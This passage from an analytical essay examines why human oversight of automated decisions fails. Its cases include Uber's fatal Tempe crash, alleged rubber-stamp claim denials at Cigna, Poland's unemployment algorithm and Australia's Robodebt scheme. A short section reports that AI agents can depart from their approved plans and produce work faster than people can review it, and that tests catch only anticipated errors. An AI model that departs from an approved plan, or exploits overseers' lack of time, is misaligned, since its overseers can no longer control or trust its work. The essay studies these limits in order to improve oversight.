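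This remedy can fail because, as Caputo also notes, reviewing paperwork encourages agencies to produce records that will pass review, whatever their real reasoning was. A caseworker could decide by the score and then write a sentence for each of the four factors, or have a language model write them. Even reasons that a caseworker sincerely holds can come from an AI, as when analysts in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues repeated an AI agent's arguments. Requiring each reason to cite a document in the file makes reasons harder to invent, but reviewers cannot tell from the text alone whether the caseworker weighed the factors before deciding. Caputo makes a legal argument for the proposal and does not report a trial comparing such reasons with a simple signature.

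### Reviewing the thresholds

Even a well-chosen cut-off can become wrong. If rents rise by a quarter while the points for low income stay the same, people who now struggle to pay will still score below 60. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may handle long COVID claims badly.

Caputo proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they rely on. It would record what the system is for, where its data came from, how well it performs for different groups, who is responsible for it and every change to it. Agencies would also have to explain how they set parameters that involve value judgements. The benefits office would have to write down that, with a cut-off of 60, it accepts 80 wrong refusals to avoid paying more people who are not entitled, and a legislator or a tenants' group could then object.

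Caputo would also require public notice of some changes, depending on whether the update substantially alters how many people an agency approves, which factors drive the outputs, how different groups fare or how the system is built. Raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 would clearly qualify, because it changes the entitlement in practice even though the statute stays the same.

The proposal would add paperwork in agencies that already have plenty. Caputo accepts that it fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then be one more layer of procedure. An office with a single scoring system could start smaller, by naming someone responsible for the cut-off, recording the reasons for it, and counting wrong refusals and wrong payments each year.

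### Training and the EU's AI literacy duty

Nguyen and colleagues recommend wider awareness, training and help with implementation. The experiment with the ACM code supports helping with implementation, because showing people a document had no measurable effect. For example, a housing lawyer could work with the programmers when they choose the points and the cut-off.

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 to organisations that provide or use AI systems, whatever the level of risk. Its original wording, which Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) quotes, required them to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Act gave little indication of what would count as compliance.

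The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also postponed the human oversight duties, changed that wording in Article 4 from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the new version expects no specific level of literacy. The new version also requires the European Commission and the member states to support organisations' efforts, for instance through practical examples that the Commission will publish.

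The phrase "to their best extent" in the old text already made the duty one of effort, so *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, overstates the change when it describes a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. But the old text also set a standard, a "sufficient level", that a regulator could have tried to define. An organisation can now point to the measures it took, even if its staff learned little from them.

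The larger limitation of AI literacy here is that it does not cover the criteria a decision should meet. A caseworker could take an excellent course on how models make mistakes and still be unable to name the four factors in the housing law. The office would have to teach those criteria separately, and Article 4 does not clearly require it to.

### What enforcement can add

Enforcement can reach people whom training does not, because other organisations learn from a published fine that a rule exists. Enforcement also changes the incentives for an employer that is withholding a bad audit. New York's system is poorly suited to doing either. According to *Null Compliance*, the law relies on complaints, gives DCWP no powers to investigate on its own initiative and does not let job seekers sue. DCWP has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and DLA Piper expects that employers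 may face stricter enforcement.

Requiring every employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool, and to explain why the law does or does not apply, would be more effective than raising fines. Employers could no longer remain unaware of the law, and any that answered falsely would be taking a clear risk. Heavy penalties can backfire here too, and Nguyen and colleagues favour adding rewards for people who engage with accountability early.

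### Is this just ordinary non-compliance?

A lawyer might object that "criteria disengagement" is a new name for an old problem, and that the name may make the problem sound more forgivable. On this view, people have always broken rules they did not know about, and the legal answer has always been that ignorance is generally no excuse. The tribunal can reverse the refusal of Applicant A without asking whether the caseworker had heard of the four factors.

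The objection is right about liability. If not knowing the criteria became a defence, the office would save money by never teaching them.

It is less convincing as a guide to prevention. If New York fined every employer in the sample that breaks the law, it would punish those that withheld an audit in the same way as those that had never heard of the requirement. A letter explaining the law might be enough for employers that did not know about it, but employers that withheld an audit would learn nothing new from it.

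Failure in the wider sense can also occur without anyone breaking a rule they were given. A caseworker who refuses Applicant A because 55 is below 60 may be following the office's instructions exactly. The problem started with the choice of points and a cut-off that could not express the legal test, and calling it non-compliance by the caseworker hides this. Professional codes raise a similar difficulty, because a developer who ignores one may not have broken any law.

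Nguyen and colleagues add that non-compliance normally comes to light after a violation, but people can lose touch with the criteria long before one occurs. An auditor could check for this before the system refuses anyone, by asking the caseworkers to name the four factors and the programmers to explain the cut-off.

The objection does expose a weakness in the category, because people in the same organisation can know different amounts about the criteria. A caseworker may never have learned them, while the manager who cancelled the training to save money knew what the caseworkers would miss.

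## Overseers who are responsible but lack the time or power to intervene

A manager can cause wrong refusals by cancelling training, which leaves caseworkers ignorant of the criteria. Tripling their caseload or forbidding them to reject the system's recommendations can cause just as many, even if every caseworker knows the criteria perfectly.

An attentive, honest and informed overseer can still fail because of how the organisation designed the job. Such an overseer has only nominal responsibility, which means formal responsibility without the authority, time or information to intervene. This type of failure is the main challenge to a classification by state of mind because, unlike blame shifting, over-reliance and criteria disengagement, it does not depend on what someone intended, noticed or knew. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a review of lessons from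 industrial disasters, that many accidents happen even when everything in a system works as intended. They recommend assuming that operators generally acted in good faith on the information they had.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over if the software failed, was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

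| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | The software detected Herzberg but did not recognise a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have been expected to see Herzberg |
| About 2 | Full braking could have stopped the car in time until this point |
| 1.2 | The software determined that a collision was imminent but did not brake |
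| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer |

Uber had designed the software to wait one second before braking hard, which gave it time to discard false alarms and gave the operator time to take over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash entirely, and by then it was too late to do so. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one.

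*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses the crash as an example of misplaced responsibility. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The defence lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent Vasquez out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

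Vasquez had the power to intervene. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and a television programme was streaming on Vasquez's phone throughout. The defence said Vasquez was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

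But the job made distraction likely. The NTSB noted that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse when failures are rare. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, even though it seldom checked the videos from inside the cars. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, but operators still had to do the same monotonous work alone.

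After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, left the factory-fitted automatic braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Vasquez could have watched the road, but only Uber could have made these changes.

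### How a crumple zone differs from blame shifting

The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant during its partial meltdown in 1979 are a better example of powerless overseers. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a critical tank, so operators inferred it from another, misleading reading. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press initially blamed human error, although the operators had responded to the information the plant's designers had given them.

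Elish writes that an operator can end up bearing the blame "accidentally or intentionally". A company can deliberately appoint an overseer to take the blame, but ordinary rules and habits can have the same effect even if nobody meant them to protect manufacturers. American aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even when software controls most of the flight. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

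Elish also gives a counterexample. After the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, newspapers blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The accidents became public only after months of investigation, when the manufacturer was already known to be at fault. Operators are more exposed to blame when an accident makes news immediately and a camera has filmed them, as in Tempe.

A defender of the classification could ask about the state of mind of whoever designed the job. A benefits manager who knows that caseworkers cannot check files at the required pace, and wants only their signatures, is acting deliberately. Another manager may sincerely overestimate what a tired person can notice, or may never have asked what a proper review requires. This reply covers many cases, but a workload can grow without anyone choosing it, as when colleagues leave or a software update speeds up the system. It therefore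 makes sense to ask whether the overseer could have intervened before asking what the overseer was thinking.

### When decisions arrive faster than people can check them

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) makes the argument about time precise for software companies where AI agents write code, automated tests check it and a person approves it. It defines *G* as the number of decisions that need approval in a given period, and *H* as the number a person can properly verify in that period. If *G* is much larger than *H*, approval becomes a formality.

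A responsibility vacuum occurs when a decision takes effect even though nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the underlying material, so even an expert can lack it.

Suppose a caseworker has six hours a day to review refusals and a full check takes 12 minutes, so *H* is 30 a day (360 ÷ 12). The caseworker fully checks as many files as possible and signs the rest unread. Suppose also that 5% of refusals are wrong and that a full check always finds the error.

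| Refusals per day (*G*) | Minutes available for each | Share checked | Wrong refusals caught | Wrong refusals signed unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 100% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 60 | 6 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 3 | 25% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 360 | 1 | 8% | 1.5 | 16.5 |

The caseworker works equally hard and catches the same number of errors in every row. But every refusal has the same signature, so an auditor cannot tell from the record which ones the caseworker read.

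Romanchuk and Bondar make the stronger claim that verification collapses abruptly beyond a certain ratio of *G* to *H*. The table shows a gradual decline instead, because a caseworker who cannot check every file can still check some properly. A collapse is more plausible if managers insist on equal time for every file, since a caseworker may learn nothing useful in three minutes about a case that needs 12. Their paper is conceptual and contains no data that could settle the matter.

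They also argue that adding automated tests makes the problem worse, because a busy reviewer looks at the test results instead of the code. The trial in which a coloured traffic light improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning suggests that this is not always true. A signal can also help a reviewer decide where to look.

The word "vacuum" also goes too far if it suggests that no one can answer for the decisions. Someone at the benefits office decided to have one caseworker sign 360 refusals a day, and a tribunal can question that person or hold the office to account. But no individual could meaningfully answer for each refusal.

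### Approval in seconds, and disagreement at a cost

A lawsuit against the American health insurer Cigna alleges an extreme version of this problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* gives the suit's central figures, which come from the news organisation ProPublica: an algorithm called PxDx denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, and Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the suit also alleges that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month.

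At 1.2 seconds each, 60,000 rejections would take 20 hours. Even a director who did nothing else for 20 eight-hour days would have had less than ten seconds per claim. If the figures are right, nobody reviewed these claims individually in any ordinary sense. But the figures do not show whether the doctors could have refused to work at that speed, so it is unclear how much of their responsibility was only nominal.

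No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed, including claims for breach of fiduciary duty. Courthouse News reported that the judge relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was necessary. Georgetown Law's *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al* lists an order of dismissal dated 13 August 2026. However, at least part of the case seems to have continued, because two plaintiffs and Cigna ask for more time to prepare in Georgetown Law's *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026).

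Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Job advisers had formal authority to change a person's category but lacked the time and freedom to do so. The EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

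Even overseers who are allowed to disagree with a system may lack the time to do so. Critics of immigration enforcement software at the UK Home Office, including the campaign group Privacy International, say that officials must give reasons for rejecting its recommendations but not for accepting them. If an official has three minutes per case and an explanation takes five, each rejection also uses up time meant for the next case, while accepting takes one click. Requiring reasons for both decisions would remove this imbalance, but it would also take up time that officials could have spent checking the recommendations.

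### Supervising AI agents

AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves, make the shortage of time worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that users have to approve an agent's actions, follow its plan and foresee what could go wrong while also trying to finish a task. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, messages and code faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

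Agents often ask for permission before they act, and users who receive many requests stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They cite a study in which experienced software developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed the tests. These shortcuts save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests catch only the problems that someone thought to test for.

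Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of automation weakens the skills that oversight requires. Their position paper draws partly on early studies and users' own accounts, so it does not establish how quickly this happens. They want developers to add pauses at important steps and build interfaces that help users catch up with what an agent has done. They also want employers to rotate staff and teach them to recognise fatigue. Pauses will achieve little, though, if employers still expect the same number of approvals each day.

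### Feeling responsible without having a choice

A designer can give people fewer ways to make a mistake instead of asking them to check more. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility by having 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency, participants had seven seconds to choose one of six listed responses or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system greyed out responses it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from.

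Participants with one available response felt less responsible than those in the other groups, and felt they had less knowledge and less influence on the outcome. They also decided faster and more accurately, but the AI never removed the correct response, so they only had to accept the one they were given. Felt responsibility and accuracy did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six responses.

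The researchers made every response in the last emergency lead to a crash, so that everyone experienced a bad outcome before answering the questions about responsibility. Nobody could have prevented that crash, yet people who had a menu of options took more responsibility than people who had only one option. This may be partly because they had made more mistakes in the earlier rounds. Still, the result suggests that an organisation could make overseers feel responsible by offering them choices that change nothing. Faas and colleagues call these "pseudo-choices" and say they should not satisfy a legal requirement for oversight.

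### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, made a broader objection in 2022 after examining 41 policy documents from around the world. He argued that laws requiring human oversight give people a task that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and that such laws can therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can buy a poor algorithm, add an overseer and assure the public that the arrangement is safe. If the algorithm fails, the overseer is the obvious person to blame. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence, before using a particular system, that people can oversee it.

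The EDPS describes the same reasoning in a company. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

Others think that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four:

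- Causal power means that the overseer can change what the system does or what effects it has. A stop button that does not work gives no such power.
- Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a response.
- Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. A job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders does not meet this condition.
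- Fitting intentions mean that the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. They cite studies in which people caught automated errors. They also describe a design in which software decides alone when only one answer is plausible and otherwise gives a person a shortlist. This design improved accuracy on some tasks.

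The two positions are closer than they seem. Sterz and colleagues explain four conditions that oversight needs in order to work, but they don't show that employers usually meet them. Green's demand for evidence is about who must prove that the conditions are met, and when. A benefits office could use the four conditions as a design checklist, then plant known errors in test files to see whether caseworkers find them. It should do this before the system handles real applications, because otherwise people could be wrongly refused before the office learns that the oversight does not work.

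### Matching accountability to control

Accountability should match control, as Grote and colleagues argue. In their view, control includes being able to understand, predict and influence a system. But a person in control can pass accountability to someone who has no control.

An organisation can correct the mismatch in two ways. The benefits office, for example, could give caseworkers more time and authority, or it could hold the manager who sets the caseload accountable for wrong refusals, much as British banking rules do with senior managers. Grote and colleagues offer a theory and do not compare organisations that tried this with others that did not, but they cite research in which accountability caused people less stress when they had more control over their work.

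Nobody should have to approve more decisions than the available review time divided by the time a proper check takes. Under this limit, an office with 120 refusals a day would need four caseworkers instead of the one it has now, which could cancel much of the saving from automation. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that every solution has drawbacks. They say an organisation that will not slow the system down can make someone responsible for whole batches of decisions, or openly let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation.

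Someone responsible for a batch would probably check a sample. The EDPS warns that a sample reveals errors only after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may never learn that the system treated them wrongly. Sampling may be acceptable when the risk is a late payment of €20, but it is a poor way to protect someone who could lose their home. The office could limit the damage by letting the system approve clear claims and saving caseworkers' time for refusals.

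### The power to stop a system

A caseworker who finds the same error in ten files can override each refusal, but someone must also have the power to suspend the rule that caused the error. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

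Overseers may need more than the power to stop a system. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish overseers who can only halt a process or let it continue from those who choose between options or work with the system throughout. In their example, a route planner can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, several routes to choose from, or a say in each stage of the planning. They argue that people who can only accept or reject are especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to intervene.

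Giving overseers more influence also has a disadvantage. Chiodo and colleagues argue that frequent human input makes it easier to explain a process but harder to say who was responsible for the result. The EDPS says that overseers can use their power to intervene only if they do not fear consequences from their employer.

### Legal tests of meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid this rule just by having someone sign each decision. They said that human involvement must be meaningful and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

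In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a lender had then refused to lend. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency and the lender could divide the work so that neither had to give the applicant the full protection of Article 22.

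The ruling makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a person's, but the meaning of "strongly" is still open to dispute. The EDPS guidance of September 2025 offers no legal interpretation, but it suggests a cautious approach: where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organisation should treat the system as if it were acting by itself and arrange effective oversight accordingly. This approach does not depend on what a person was thinking when they approved a decision, unlike the duty in Article 14 of the AI Act to help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

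A high rate of agreement does not prove that staff rely on a system too much, because its recommendations may usually be right. Spanish police, for example, followed the recommendations of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an audit that the EDPS cites. That figure alone does not show whether officers were accepting the recommendations without checking them. A tribunal could learn more by asking how many files the caseworker had that day, how long a proper check takes and what happened to colleagues who overrode the system. If the caseworker had three minutes for a check that takes 12, the tribunal can conclude, without knowing what the caseworker was thinking, that the office did not allow enough time for a meaningful review.

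## How the failures combine: Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used the Robodebt scheme to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits, many of whom owed nothing. The rule that caseworkers had to apply was unlawful, so giving them more time for each file would not have fixed the scheme. A second department, Social Services, was responsible for the law on benefits.

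The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, was a public inquiry into what went wrong. Barnoldlaw's blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the inquiry's overview of the scheme. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out the inquiry's findings about individual officials.

### How averaging created false debts

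Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Employers told the tax office only the total they had paid over a longer period, often a full year. The Robodebt system compared this total with the income the person had declared. If the two differed, it sent a letter asking the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain it or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period. It then treated each fortnight's share as the person's real income and calculated a debt.

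Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. Someone has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, reports no income and receives the full benefit. They then find a job, stop claiming and earn $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13. Their employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| During the 13 fortnights on benefit | What really happened | What the system assumed |
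|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Total debt | $0 | $5,850 |

With the scheme's 10% penalty, the department would demand $6,435 from someone who had reported everything correctly.

Averaging gives the right answer for a person who earns the same amount every fortnight. Human Services had occasionally used it before, usually when the recipient agreed and other evidence suggested a regular income. But in 2014 the department found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. This figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but officials had it before the scheme went to Cabinet.

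They also had reason to expect the system to use averaging often, because in pilots in 2015 about 60% of people did not respond when the department contacted them. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those the online system had dealt with. The software also sometimes counted the same wages twice because it failed to match an employer's name, much like the error in the housing case.

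### Which checks disappeared and who remained

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained unexplained, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Robodebt was supposed to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and its expected savings depended on keeping officers out of the process. By late 2016 the system was sending 20,000 letters a week, whereas officers had reviewed about that many files in a year.

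The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters and told officers to direct people to the website. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that the first online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

The department left the checking to recipients, who had to disprove its figure or accept a debt. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Others had worked for businesses that no longer existed. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could not easily find the mistake.

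Many people still oversaw the scheme as a whole. Ministers and senior officials could have suspended it, and lawyers in both departments could have told them it was unlawful. Outside the departments, the Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate the scheme, and a tribunal could cancel individual debts.

Compliance officers had less power. One of them, Colleen Taylor, warned supervisors in 2016 that the process did not gather enough information to calculate debts properly. Taylor wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, but the inquiry found that the head failed to engage with the concerns. Officers like Taylor had at most nominal responsibility for the debts, because they could see the problem but could not change the rule.

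### From misreading the law to hiding it

The scheme began with a mistake about the law. In June 2014 officials in Human Services proposed using averaging more widely and wrote that legislation was "not a barrier", citing a provision that allowed averaging only in specific circumstances. The two officials who defended this reading, Jayson Ryman and Scott Britton, were not lawyers, and the inquiry found no evidence that they knew at the time that the plan was unlawful. This mistake is close to criteria disengagement, as is the 10% penalty. The law allowed a penalty only if a recipient had failed to report income, but nobody seems to have considered whether averaging could prove that.

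Ignorance of the legal problem explains only the first few months. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. Social Services raised this objection with Human Services in January 2015, and Human Services removed references to averaging from a draft brief in response. The final brief to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, still stated that the plan needed a change in the law. But the proposal that reached a Cabinet committee in March stated that no legislation was necessary and that the method of assessing income would not change. The inquiry concluded that the proposal was likely to mislead ministers who did not know the plan's history.

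Officials misled an outside reviewer, the Ombudsman, when it asked about the scheme's legal basis in 2017. Social Services had just obtained new advice that averaging was acceptable as a "last resort", and sent it without the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, the department handed it over but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the objection in it. The Ombudsman's report did not question whether averaging was legal, and ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that it was.

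In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services a further warning, advising in a draft that the law did not permit averaging in this way. The department paid the firm but never had the advice finalised, and the scheme continued for more than a year afterwards.

Much of this was concealment rather than blame shifting, like a New York employer's decision to withhold an unfavourable bias audit. Officials who hid the 2014 advice kept Cabinet and the Ombudsman from seeing that anyone had anything to answer for. The classification needs to include deliberate concealment too.

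The government's public defence came closer to blame shifting. Human Services repeatedly said that it averaged income only when recipients had not supplied better information, which made the false debts sound like the recipients' fault. The inquiry also found that the human services minister, Alan Tudge, abused his power by using information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The government moved the burden of proof to recipients mainly to save money on staff rather than to shift blame.

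### Outputs treated as fact

Under Robodebt, the department treated a calculated income as a real one, but this did not require automation bias. An official who programs a system to do this has made a rule, and staff who follow the rule are carrying out instructions. Both can do so without unknowingly trusting the software.

The inquiry found some careless assumptions about the data. Officials assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant hundreds of thousands of debts. But a discrepancy did not always mean an overpayment, and earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the money. Internal lawyers later seem to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report income. These assumptions could be signs of over-reliance, but pressure to deliver savings explains them equally well.

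The evidence is clearer that officials trusted one another too readily. The head of Social Services signed a letter assuring the Ombudsman that the scheme met legal requirements, without checking and without knowing about the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman gave this assurance substantial weight. A warning that software makes mistakes would not have helped either of them, because the claim they accepted came from people.

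### Where intent remains uncertain

Two inquiries differed on whether Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services who helped write the Cabinet proposal, meant to mislead Cabinet. The Royal Commission concluded that he did. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that he intentionally misled officials at Social Services by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. But it was not satisfied that he meant to mislead the Cabinet committee, because colleagues might by then have persuaded him that no new law was necessary.

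Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, is hard to classify for another reason. The Royal Commission accepted that Wilson did not know in 2015 that Human Services would go ahead with averaging, but concluded that Wilson had avoided asking too closely. Wilson chose not to find out, like an employer that avoids commissioning a bias audit. The two inquiries agree about Wilson's later conduct, both finding that Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

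Other findings do not settle the question of intent. The Royal Commission could not conclude that Ryman or Britton meant to mislead Cabinet when they were involved in removing the reference to averaging. It suggested that the official responsible for the Clayton Utz advice may have dithered because the advice would cause trouble for a superior. In its view, Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question about the change in legal position. The anti-corruption inquiry made no corruption finding against Morrison. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, it blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading.

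### Refunds, compensation and consequences

The scheme collapsed after two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The government's Solicitor-General advised in September that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. In November the government stopped raising debts on that basis and conceded the second case.

The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and the Commission was confident that there had been other such deaths. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion, but Robodebt saved about $406 million and cost about $971 million to run and dismantle.

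A first class action settlement led to payments of about $112 million in 2022. After an appeal, the government agreed to a second settlement, which the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) valued at $548.5 million. The court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the settlement includes a further $475 million in compensation, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share.

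Individual officials have faced fewer consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, according to Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from "robodebt"*. It eventually investigated them, and in March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made during the investigation.

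### How one failure led to another

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for links between the conditions in their framework. They counted a link only if a source described one condition as producing, enabling or strengthening another. They found 13 candidates and kept the eight with at least three supporting passages. The links are therefore based on what researchers and interviewees said about AI systems. Robodebt, which used fixed rules, shows what happened in one organisation over several years.

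One of the eight links runs from responsibility spread across many people and organisations to the shifting of accountability. Robodebt partly fits this link. Human Services ran the system, Social Services was responsible for the law, and they often kept legal advice from each other. When the tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, Human Services corrected the individual case and usually did not refer the ruling to Social Services. The split in responsibility did more to keep evidence from people who could have acted on it than to give either department someone to blame.

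Nguyen and colleagues also argue that systems become harder to understand as responsibility spreads, and that this helps people shift accountability. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough to do by hand, but a lack of information protected the scheme. Recipients could not understand their debts because the department did not explain them, and the tribunal's first-level rulings were unpublished, so other recipients could not rely on them.

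The link from economic pressure to neglect of standards fell below that threshold, but Robodebt offers stronger evidence for it. The Royal Commission described a powerful drive for savings and a feeling among officials that they had to "just get it done". Human Services kept going while lawyers at Social Services were still warning about the law. But this is only one case, and the pressure both distracted people from a standard and gave them a reason to hide it once they knew about it.

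Robodebt suggests another sequence, in which an honest mistake leads to deliberate concealment. If officials had admitted in June 2014 that they had misread the law, they would have faced almost no consequences. By 2017 the same admission would have meant refunding thousands of people and explaining why nobody had acted on the earlier advice. The Royal Commission thought that the chief lawyer at Human Services faced this problem in 2018, when a new head of department asked whether the scheme was lawful. A frank answer would have raised the question of why the lawyer had not given it the year before. The lawyer said the legal position was strong. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* includes that exchange among the events its inquiry examined, but neither of the inquiry's two corruption findings concerns the exchange.

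### What would have stopped the scheme

Attaching the 2014 legal advice to the Cabinet proposal was the remedy most likely to have stopped Robodebt. The Royal Commission now recommends this for all new budget proposals whose legality depends on a change in the law. Ministers would have seen that the proposal said no legislation was necessary while the advice suggested otherwise, and both departments would have had to explain the difference. This would have worked whether officials left the advice out deliberately or never understood it.

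The remedy might not have worked. Officials might have obtained more convenient advice, as they did in 2017, though the Royal Commission doubted that advice of that quality would have survived scrutiny by Cabinet and other agencies. The government could also have tried to make averaging lawful, but it would have had to ask Parliament to change people's entitlements for past years, and the Commission expected strong opposition.

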